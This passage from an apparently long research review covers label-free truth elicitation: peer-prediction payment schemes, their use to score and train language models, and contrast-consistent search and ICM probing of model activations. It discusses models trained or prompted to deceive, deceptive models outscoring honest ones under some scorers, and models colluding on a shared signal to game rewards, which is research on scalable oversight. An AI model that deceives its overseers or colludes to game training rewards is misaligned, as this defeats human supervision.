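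Miller and colleagues propose making each rater fund someone else's payment, so that the raters can't all gain by colluding. In the example, always reporting "like" would then earn zero, the same as honest reporting earns on average, but it would still save the raters the trouble of trying the product. Another modification makes honest reporting pay strictly more than any other equilibrium, but according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the payer still needs full knowledge of the probabilities.

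### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scheme that works without this knowledge, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Let xₖ be the share who actually give answer k, and let yₖ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. A person who gives answer k and predicts shares p₁, p₂ and so on receives two scores:

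- an information score, ln(xₖ / yₖ);
- a prediction score, Σⱼ xⱼ·ln(pⱼ / xⱼ), which the payer may multiply by a positive weight.

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The information score is positive for answers that are more common than people predicted.

Honest answers earn higher expected scores because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. In the product example, raters who liked the product expect 71% of others to like it, and those who disliked it expect 54%. Someone who liked it therefore believes the crowd's average prediction is probably too low. With very many honest raters, this person expects an information score of 0.04 from an honest report and −0.34 from a lie. For someone who disliked the product, the scores are 0.15 and −0.19. The payer can calculate the payments without knowing the probabilities 0.5, 0.85 and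 0.45, but the raters must all believe in the same three values.

Answering truthfully is also the equilibrium with the highest reward. However, as Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, the guarantee requires the number of people answering each question to grow without limit. A later version works for small groups, but always giving the same answer earns the maximum reward in that version. Shnayder and colleagues add that asking people for predictions is cumbersome and that people reason badly about probabilities.

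### Surprisingly popular answers

Even honest answers can be wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% say yes, but on average they expect 75% to. "Yes" is then less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular, so the rule picks "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

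This works because an answer gets more votes if it is right than if it is wrong. People who know how many votes it gets in each case, but not whether it is right, predict something in between, so they underestimate the votes for the right answer. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. It isn't, and 60% do. Someone who knows both percentages and finds both cases equally likely predicts 75%, which is too high for yes and therefore too low for no, the right answer.

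Votes alone can't identify the correct answer, even if people also report how confident they are. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite answers. One asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
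| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| People who would say yes if the other answer were right | 95% | 17% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The predictions separate the two cases because they depend on how people would have voted if the other answer were right.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, each judged by 12 to 51 people. The items covered state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on the capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split nearly evenly. On items where people also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

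With the artworks, the rule corrected a bias toward low estimates. Most art is cheap, so people hesitate to call a piece expensive, and majority voting makes this bias worse. For a $100,000 artwork, the average art professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed to call a piece expensive from 50% to about 25%.

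These gains are probably larger than the rule would achieve on ordinary questions. Each statement about a capital named the state's largest city, a tempting wrong answer, and the researchers chose general knowledge questions so that the majority had been wrong on about half of them in pilot tests. The rule can also only find the best answer given what people know, so it fails if the available evidence is misleading. And someone who wants an answer to win could predict that fewer people will choose it than they really expect. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with Bayesian truth serum payments.

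### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

If raters judge several similar tasks, the payer can measure blind agreement directly, without asking for predictions. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed such a scheme for yes/no judgments. In the version that Shnayder and colleagues describe, a rater gains 1 if their report matches another rater's on a shared task, and loses 1 if their report on a second task matches the other rater's report on a third.

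Suppose two honest raters both say yes on 40% of tasks, both say no on 30%, and differ on 30%, with each saying yes 55% of the time. They agree on 70% of shared tasks, while their answers to unrelated tasks match 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. The average payment is the difference, 0.195. If both always say yes, their answers match on shared and unrelated tasks alike, so they earn zero. If both reverse every answer, they still earn 0.195, so the label-swap ambiguity remains. A rater who reverses answers while the other stays honest earns −0.195.

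This is more complicated with more than two signals. The table gives an invented example of how two graders' honest judgments might be related. Each entry is the probability that the graders give a particular pair of grades to the same essay, minus the probability that they give that pair to two different essays.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| **Medium** | −0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
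| **High** | −0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Honest graders earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. If both report "high" whenever they think "medium", they also collect the two entries of 0.05 and earn 0.32. Shnayder and colleagues remove this advantage with the correlated agreement mechanism, which counts any pair with a positive entry as a match. Honest graders then earn 0.32, the sum of all the positive entries, and no strategy can earn more.

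Merging "medium" and "high" still earns as much as honesty, however. This weaker guarantee is called informed truthfulness. It means that no strategy earns more than honesty, and reports that ignore the essay earn strictly less. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two signals have the same pattern of positive and negative entries in the table, but here "medium" and "high" do. The payer needs to know only the signs in the table and can estimate them from the reports if there are many tasks.

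These guarantees concern average payments, so they assume raters don't mind risk. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stricter standard, under which a rater is at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by lying. Only fairly simple scoring rules can meet this standard.

### Payment as shared information

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck found a common principle behind these schemes. In Kong's account (2016), *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, each rater receives a measure of the mutual information between their report r and another rater's report s. The standard measure is

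Σ P(r, s)·ln[P(r, s) / (P(r)·P(s))]

where the sum covers all pairs of reports. It is zero if the reports are unrelated. A rater who changes a signal before reporting it can lose information about the other rater's signal but can't add any, so no distortion raises the payment. In the yes/no example, honest raters share 0.08 units of information, and raters who always say yes share none. Other measures of information lead to the schemes of Miller and colleagues, Prelec, and Dasgupta and Ghosh.

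### When raters share a cheaper signal

The argument about distortion assumes that raters start from the signal the payer wants. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider raters who may prefer to avoid the effort of judging carefully. Shnayder and colleagues summarize the difficulty by saying that raters may coordinate on an unintended source of signals that pays better than honesty.

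Suppose half of the essays in a class are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. Graders who read the essays earn 0.195, as in the yes/no example. If they all call long essays good and short ones bad, they agree on every shared essay and on half of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 without reading. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help, because length varies from essay to essay. Paying by mutual information also favors length, with 0.69 for reporting length and 0.08 for reading. A grader who starts reading while the others still report length earns about zero. This problem resembles the one with the three rules that tracked politicians' parties, except that here the payments encourage graders to use the misleading feature.

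A trusted grader who checks some of the essays can solve the problem, but it matters how the payer rewards the unchecked ones. Suppose the payer applies the same scoring rule to checked essays, using the trusted grader as the other rater, so that reading earns 0.195 and reporting length earns zero. If the payer uses peer prediction for the unchecked essays and everyone else reports length, a grader gains by reading only if the trusted grader checks more than 72% of the essays. Gao and colleagues propose paying a fixed amount for unchecked essays instead. Reading then pays better than reporting length however few essays the trusted grader checks and whatever the other graders do, as long as the rewards are large enough to cover the effort. Gao and colleagues prove that such a scheme gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks than a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms.

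Dasgupta and Ghosh are less enthusiastic about random checks, which they say waste too much effort at the scale needed. They prove that if a trusted rater has any chance of judging each task, honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium of their scheme. But they assume that raters who make no effort do no better than random guessing, so the proof doesn't cover raters who share a shortcut, such as judging answers by length.

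It is unclear how often real people find the better-paid equilibria. Shnayder and colleagues cite compelling evidence from one experiment that these equilibria matter. In another experiment they cite, uninformative equilibria didn't seem to be a problem, perhaps because the many possible signals made coordination harder. In a review of the field, Lehmann (2024) suggests that simple, intuitive schemes may be easier to test and apply.

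### Scoring and training language models

A language model's training rewards take the place of money. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score models' answers and to train them. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer (the target) before and after reading another model's answer (the source). The source's score is

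ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

averaged over all targets and experts. If reading the source raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is ln 3 = 1.10. If the source is misleading and lowers the probability to 0.1, the score is −0.69. Averaged over many questions, this estimates the mutual information between the two models' answers. The search for mutually predictable labels by Wen, Ankner and colleagues uses a similar idea.

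This differs from asking models to rate each other. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), for example, each model ranks all the models' anonymized answers, including its own, by quality. The models must be able to recognize a good answer, while the expert only has to estimate how likely a text is.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them told to deceive, then supplied answers for scoring. The questions came from a collection of about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects, and the only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about one-sixtieth the size of Llama. The researchers then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring one. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that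 judged the answers directly.

They also measured how well the scores tracked whether individual answers were correct, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares peer prediction with direct judgments by a model of the same size as the expert.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, direct judgment |
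|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction worked better when the experts were small, and direct judgment worked better when they were large. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the source, and a misleading source makes its predictions worse. This could explain why large experts are less useful, but not why their scores favored wrong answers.

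The correlations are low partly because an answer can only be right or wrong. Averaging scores and accuracy by subject gave a correlation of 0.50 overall and 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

The scores could simply reward answers that resemble the majority's. Qiu and colleagues tested this with models from different families, half of them honest and half deceptive, and small experts still did better than large ones. In a group of four copies of Llama, though, the share of deceptive models mattered. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers outscored honest models once they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

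### What the guarantee covers

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-paying equilibrium if all the models and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. They call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker result without it. If the models' and experts' beliefs come independently from one population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are at least

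(16·V/ε)·ln(V/ε + |A|/δ)

models and as many experts. Here V measures how much beliefs can vary, ε is the most that a model can gain by deviating, |A| is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With V = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires 720 of each. If the answers can be any text shorter than 1,024 characters, it requires about 800,000. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the training experiment, with four models and one expert, is far outside what the theorem covers.

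In both theorems, a model is honest if it reports its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose three of four models believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Each one's answer helps the expert predict the other two, while the fourth model's correct answer, Canberra, makes them harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can help the expert predict less-informed ones, since someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But the model would have to include that guess in its answer, for example by mentioning that many people think the capital is Sydney. Language models often share mistakes, as the panels of judges did, so training on these scores could reinforce those mistakes.

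The first theorem rules out equilibria with higher rewards only when each model bases its report on its own answer, and the second shows only that a model gains little by changing its behavior alone. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that collusion needs further research, since neither theorem covers models that coordinate on some other signal. Models trained from the same starting point could coordinate this way without communicating, for instance by adopting the same phrases.

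Choosing an expert takes labels too. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This step matters because an expert of the wrong size can make the scores favor wrong answers. But people can do it only for tasks they can check, and the best expert for those may not be the best for harder ones.

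## Do the classical conditions hold for truth in language model activations?

Peer prediction scores models' answers, whereas contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues, looks for truth in their activations. CCS's only constraint is that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Most of the conditions that make such constraints work elsewhere either fail for a model's activations or are not known to hold.

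### How contrast-consistent search works

A contrast pair is the same question completed once with "Yes" and once with "No". From "Are cats mammals?" CCS makes two texts, x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No", and exactly one of them is true. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on both texts and record the activations at the end of each.
2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation.
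3. Train a linear probe p, which turns each result into a probability that the text is true, by minimizing a loss that contains no labels.
4. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The subtraction, called normalization, is used because the two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose one activation is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", and another is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. The first averages 1 over the "Yes" texts and −1 over the "No" texts, so subtracting the averages makes it 0 everywhere. The second averages 0 over each group if the answer to half of the questions is yes, so the subtraction leaves it unchanged.

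The loss for each question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes low confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The second term penalizes a probe that always outputs 0.5, but on its own it would be zero for a probe that always outputs 0. With both terms, the best constant probe always outputs 0.4 and has a loss of 0.2.

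Burns and colleagues argue that truth has a consistency structure that few other features of a language model are likely to share. A question's topic, for example, seems to lack it. Both halves of the cat question are about animals, so a probe that detected animals would give them the same probability and have a loss of at least 0.2. Only a feature that reverses between the two halves can bring the loss near zero.

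### Any labeling of the questions fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question mentions an animal. Their first theorem says that the probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has the lowest possible loss, and that its answers are exactly h. Substitution confirms this:

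- the first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0;
- the second term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1;
- the averaged answer is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

In the animal example, this probe classifies "Are cats mammals? Yes" as true and "Is Paris in France? Yes" as false. It detects whether the last word matches the topic, with "Yes" matching animals and "No" matching everything else. Unlike the topic alone, this match reverses between the two halves of a pair.

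A real probe's outputs only approach 0 and 1, so the second theorem covers probes with any outputs. Given any probe and any set of yes/no answers g, we can build a new probe that matches g on every question by replacing both probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever the old probe's answer differs from g. Both probes have the same loss once its second term is corrected. The original second term is small only when at least one probability is near 0. For example, replacing 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 leaves the first term at 0.01 but lowers the second from 0.04 to 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a corrected loss that uses the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.1 before and after the replacement.

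Blum and Mitchell's graph for co-training shows why consistency allows so many labelings. This comparison is derived from their definitions and is not one of Farquhar and colleagues' results. In the graph, each "Yes" text is a dot on the left, each "No" text is a dot on the right, and each question is a line between its two texts. Connected texts must have opposite labels here instead of equal ones, but this doesn't change the number of possible labelings. Both texts contain the whole question, so each "Yes" text connects to exactly one "No" text. N questions therefore form N separate components, each with two possible labelings, which gives 2ᴺ labelings in total. For 1,000 questions that is about 10³⁰¹.

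If the two halves of a contrast pair were independent given the correct answer, any "Yes" text could occur with any "No" text whose question had the same answer. The graph linking texts that can occur together would then have just two components, and only the usual four labelings would fit. But each "Yes" text occurs only with the "No" text for the same question, so the consistency constraint never links one question to another. This is close to the case of identical views, which Blum and Mitchell called unhelpful.

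### What a linear probe rules out

The theorems show that suitable probes exist as functions of the texts, but they don't show that a linear probe can compute these functions or that training would find them. The only connection between questions in CCS is that the linear probe uses the same weights for all of them.

With few questions, requiring the probe to be linear hardly narrows the choice of labelings. A layer of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, has 5,120 activations, and 1,000 questions yield 2,000 lists of activations, one for each question paired with "yes" and one for each paired with "no". Unless some of these lists are weighted sums of others, a linear probe can fit any labeling of the questions except all "yes" or all "no", which normalization excludes. With many more questions than activations, the probe has to rely on a feature that the model encodes linearly, meaning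 that a weighted sum of the activations reveals it.

The model could encode the topic linearly without misleading CCS. Let u be 1 for questions about animals and −1 for others, and let v be 1 for texts that end in "Yes" and −1 for texts that end in "No". The probe from the first theorem must output "true" when u and v are equal and "false" when they differ. No weighted sum αu + βv + b can do this. It would have to be positive at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the values in each pair sum to 2b, which can't be both positive and negative.

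CCS can therefore pick out topic instead of truth only if the model separately encodes whether u and v differ, which is their exclusive or (XOR). But truth is also this kind of combination, because a text is true when its answer, "Yes" or "No", matches the correct one. CCS requires the model to encode this combination for the correct answer and, ideally, for nothing else.

### Do models encode "exclusive or"?

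In a forum discussion of the paper, Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, said that language models often do encode such combinations linearly. The researcher Sam Marks found the claim absurd and ran experiments to refute it, but concluded from the results that Shah was right. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports the experiments. Marks gave LLaMA-2-13B short statements about where cities are, some containing "not", with "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A model has no obvious reason to compute whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" occurs in a statement, yet linear probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy for every such combination Marks tried.

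The result held under a version of the CCS normalization. Marks subtracted separate averages from the statements with and without "not", so that no linear probe could detect "not" itself, but a probe could still detect the combination of "not" and "Alice". Marks also repeated the tests with the model's weights shuffled, and rejected the idea that a large network contains these combinations by chance.

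If models encoded every combination as strongly as the basic features, ordinary probes would rarely work on new kinds of text. Suppose someone trains a probe for truth only on "Alice" statements. Among these, "true" and "truth matches Alice" are the same thing, so the probe gives both equal weight. On "Bob" statements the two disagree and cancel out, leaving the probe at chance. But a truth probe that Marks trained on "Alice" statements did well on "Bob" statements. (Moving from statements without "not" to statements with it worked less well.)

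Models probably do encode these combinations, but only weakly. When the directions in Marks's data are ranked by how much the activations vary along them, "not" appeared in the first and "Alice" in the third, while their combination appeared only from the sixth onward. Shah also expects basic features to be more prominent than combinations. But even a weak encoding can mislead CCS, because normalization removes the most prominent competing feature, the last word.

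Replies in the discussion also suggest that the effect is not universal or complete. One person who tried a similar test on another model got above 90% on each of two features but at most 75% on their exclusive or. A probe can reach 75% without any encoding of exclusive or by detecting whether at least one of the features is present, which gives the same answer in three of the four cases. Another commenter proved that a layer needs at least 2^(n/2) activations to encode all combinations of n features, including combinations of three or more. A layer with 5,120 activations could do this for at most 24 features, and language models surely track far more.

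Combinations can also arise as a by-product. If a model stores a and b, each 0 or 1, and also stores "a and b" because that is useful, a linear probe can compute their exclusive or as a + b − 2·(a and b). This would explain why probes can read some combinations that the model has no use for.

The feature a CCS probe finds depends on which features a model combines with the final answer. Farquhar and colleagues got probes to follow random words or a character's opinion inserted into the prompt, so truth is not the only feature CCS can find. Opinions are the more worrying case because it is natural for a text predictor to track whether an answer matches the character's opinion, but not whether "banana" and "Yes" occur together.

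*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) criticizes CCS for implicitly assuming that knowledge is the most prominent difference left after normalization. Its remedy, as Canavan and colleagues describe it, is to sort the contrast pairs into clusters and normalize each cluster separately. In the example above, if one cluster holds all the animal questions, "last word matches topic" is 1 for every "Yes" text in it and −1 for every "No" text, so subtracting the cluster's averages removes it. Truth remains if each cluster contains as many questions answered "yes" as "no". But if the clusters separated questions answered "yes" from those answered "no", the subtraction would remove truth too.

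### Two views, or three

The two halves of a contrast pair are not independent given the label. Both contain the whole question, so even when the correct answer is known, one half reveals the other's topic, language and length. Abney's weaker condition for co-training fails too, because a "Yes" text about cats never occurs with a "No" text about Paris. The disagreement bound of Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester would therefore wrongly give an error rate of zero to a probe that only tracks whether the question is about animals.

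Better views are hard to imagine, because a paraphrase, a translation or a second model's activations would still describe the same claim and so have the same subject.

A third view would be easy to obtain but would probably not help. Someone could train probes on a question, its paraphrase and its translation, then apply the triplet method to their answers. But if all three probes followed popular belief, the method would measure how well they tracked it, as it did for the three rules that tracked party. Using three different models is more promising, but the judges in Kohli's study often made the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

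### Neighboring statements

Expansion, which lets self-training correct mistakes, fails if the only links are between the two halves of each contrast pair, because then no question is linked to any other. Adding paraphrases would link different wordings of the same claim, but not different claims. With 1,000 unrelated claims, each would remain isolated, so a classifier could label each one either true or false and still be perfectly consistent.

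Whether expansion holds in activation space is unknown. "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in France" have little in common as texts, but a model might place them near each other because both are true. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of task often worked on quite different ones, such as sentiment and topic classification, which suggests some shared direction. But expansion also requires the links between true statements to be dense enough to outweigh links due to topic or style, and measuring this would require labels.

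Separation, the requirement that neighbors rarely differ in their labels, fails if neighbors are texts with nearly the same words. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" differ by one word and have opposite labels. Every example would then have a neighbor from the other class, and the theorem of Wei, Shen and colleagues would guarantee nothing. CCS makes use of this failure by pairing each text with a neighbor known to have the opposite label and training the probe to separate the two. If neighbors are careful paraphrases instead, separation should nearly hold, except when a rewording drops a "not" or changes a number.

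### Environments and causes

Changing the environment can expose a misleading feature only if the feature's relation to truth changes too. Rewording the questions, translating them or switching subjects could expose features tied to vocabulary or style, but not a feature that tracks popular belief. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a common mistake however it is worded, and a probe for what most people think would classify it as true every time. Separating belief from truth would require questions that most people are known to get wrong, and choosing those requires the missing labels. Methods such as invariant risk minimization also use labels in every environment, so even suitable environments wouldn't be enough for them.

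Prompts could describe speakers with different beliefs while keeping the facts fixed. This might rule out a probe that tracks the speaker's beliefs, but it wouldn't rule out one that tracks the beliefs of the people who wrote the model's training text, because those beliefs are the same in every prompt.

Unlabeled data can help when the label causes the features, and this condition holds in part for truth and activations. Facts shape what people believe, people write down their beliefs, and a model learns from the text. But belief is closer to the activations in this chain than truth is, so the unlabeled data contain at least as much evidence about belief as about truth. Where people are wrong or have written nothing, truth can influence the activations only if the model infers it.

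In arithmetic, causation runs the other way, because the words "22 + 59 = 237" determine that the statement is false, as in the cases where unlabeled data don't help. But if the model does the sum, the result becomes a cause of its later activations. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that CCS works only if the model can judge a statement and does so while reading it, and that it isn't clear when this happens.

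### The sign and the balance

We also need a rule for deciding which end of the probe's scale means "true", which is the easiest condition to meet. Any rule that beats chance will do, such as choosing the end that agrees more often with the model's own answers. If those answers are right on 60% of questions, this rule picks the wrong end of a perfect probe only about 2% of the time with 100 questions. It fails if the model's answers are mostly false, which is one of the situations CCS was meant for.

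Burns and colleagues describe a way to determine which of the probe's two groups is "true" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, so that one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and joining them with "or" makes a true one, so the group that receives the "and" statement is "false". This resolves the label-swap ambiguity because swapping true and false turns "and" into "or". The method assumes that the probe still works on compound sentences. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

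Researchers can satisfy the balance condition by giving a dataset equal numbers of each answer, as Burns and colleagues did. Normalization depends on this balance. Suppose 90% of questions have the answer yes, and an activation is 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. It averages 0.8 over the "Yes" texts and −0.8 over the "No" texts. Normalization subtracts these averages, so the two halves of a question with the answer yes have values of 0.2 and −0.2, instead of 1 and −1. The truth signal is now a fifth of its original strength for 90% of questions, while a competing feature that splits the questions evenly keeps its full strength. If every answer is yes, normalization removes the truth signal completely.

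Canavan and colleagues expected this, but their results were more complicated. Probes trained only on correct solutions to math problems did much worse than those trained on a balanced set, while probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well or better. They call the second result surprising and don't explain it.

People can sometimes balance true and false answers without labels. If each question has two options and exactly one is right, putting them in random order makes "the first option is correct" true about half the time. This doesn't work for a collection of programs that may all be harmless, because no pair is known to contain one harmless and one malicious program. Asking "Is this harmless?" about a random half and "Is this malicious?" about the rest would balance the answers, but the model would have to represent truth in the same way for both wordings.

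### Would more rules of logic help?

CCS uses only negation, and Burns and colleagues suggest adding further consistency constraints. Constraints on "and" and "or" could rule out some probes that track something other than truth. Suppose a probe sorts statements by whether they mention an animal, so it puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Germany" in opposite groups. Joining the two with either "and" or "or" gives a statement that mentions an animal, so the probe puts both compounds in the same group. If it were sorting by truth, they would be in opposite groups, because only the "or" statement is true. In an earlier forum discussion, a more hopeful participant argued that a linear representation of truth is much simpler than a calculation of what would look true, so stricter checks should easily rule out the remaining alternatives.

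Logic alone leaves the truth of many statements undetermined. If n statements are logically independent, the rules for "and", "or" and "not" extend any of the 2ⁿ ways to label them true or false to all their combinations without contradiction. Each labeling describes the opinions of someone who reasons perfectly but may be wrong about the facts. Adding facts, such as that nothing is both a city and an animal, rules out some labelings but requires outside knowledge.

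Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that, in language models, a method with more rules might still find somebody else's opinions. Tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs obey much the same rules as knowledge. The researchers also reject the hope that there are few enough such features for someone to check each one, because models can represent very many features.

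Five of the six researchers behind the paper estimated a probability of more than 95% that CCS won't directly help anyone implement a strategy for making AI systems safe, and 70% that unsupervised consistency methods in general won't either. Their evidence on other people's beliefs is weaker than these numbers might suggest. They tried to show CCS picking up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most were still 90–95% confident in the hypothesis, and one was 75% confident.

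They also named results that would change their minds. These include a demonstration that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the beliefs it simulates, and a loss that, by its logic, there is strong reason to expect would find the model's own knowledge. One reader doubted that a model trained only to predict human text has any knowledge of its own. On this view, the nearest thing to it is an average of human opinion, and the model could develop a consistent view of its own only after further training.

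Marks distinguished two kinds of competitor. Features such as "true according to Alice" might be few and sensible enough to handle. Arbitrary combinations of features would be unmanageable, so evidence that they don't matter in practice would be good news for CCS. Shah replied that linear probes and contrast pairs are useful, but that it is better to train with labels. The 2026 experiments by Canavan and colleagues don't settle the disagreement, because they didn't test consistency rules more sophisticated than those of CCS and of a method that repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels.

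## How well do label-free methods recover truth from language models in tests?

The theorems about the CCS loss show that a probe could track almost anything, so finding out what trained probes do track takes experiments. In 2023 Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to prompts and checked which feature the probes learned. They used three models: T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tested two methods that ignore logical consistency. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences between the two halves of the contrast pairs vary most, and k-means sorts the pairs into two clusters. The team ran each method with 50 random seeds.

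The first task was to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, and CCS, PCA and k-means all did well on ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, the three methods' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PCA and k-means separated the reviews by the added word, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. A probe trained on the correct labels worked well, so the activations still contained information about sentiment.

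The second experiment tested a more realistic feature than a final "Banana" by adding an opinion to the prompt. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The label-free methods then predicted Alice's opinion. They may not have found anything like a belief, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word given as Alice's opinion matches the last word of the prompt.

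In a third experiment, the prompt showed examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. It did not include her opinion on the new text to be sorted. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, while the other methods mostly gave the right one.

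*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated these experiments on other models and found weaker effects. On Mistral-7B, including Alice's opinion cut the accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few probes predicted her opinion instead. The company experiment didn't work on any of the three models tried. Distractions therefore often ruin a probe's accuracy, but the feature it picks up instead varies by model.

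Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They cite an estimate that PCA is 97–98% as effective as CCS. The consistency requirement may therefore contribute little, and the methods' accuracy may come mostly from the contrast pairs, which make the answer a prominent difference between two texts.

### Labels that predict one another

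Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. It starts from a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, and gives each set of labels the score

U = α·Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − (number of contradictions)

P is the probability the model gives to label yᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. The first term, mutual predictability, is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept. The second term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule. α, which usually starts at 50, sets the balance between the two terms.

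Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The four claims can be labeled true or false in 16 ways. Claims 1 and 2 can't have the same label, and neither can 3 and 4, which leaves four. Mutual predictability is higher when claims 2 and 4 have the same label, which leaves two labelings, each the reverse of the other. The model's understanding of the word "harmless" then makes "true" the more likely label for 2 and 4. ICM can resolve the label-swap ambiguity through the wording of the task, while the CCS loss is the same for both labelings.

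With thousands of examples, nobody can score every labeling, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent alternatives and keep the best.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

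The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 2 with 82% probability at the first step and about 21% at the thousandth. It can also relabel earlier examples, which limits the harm from bad initial labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

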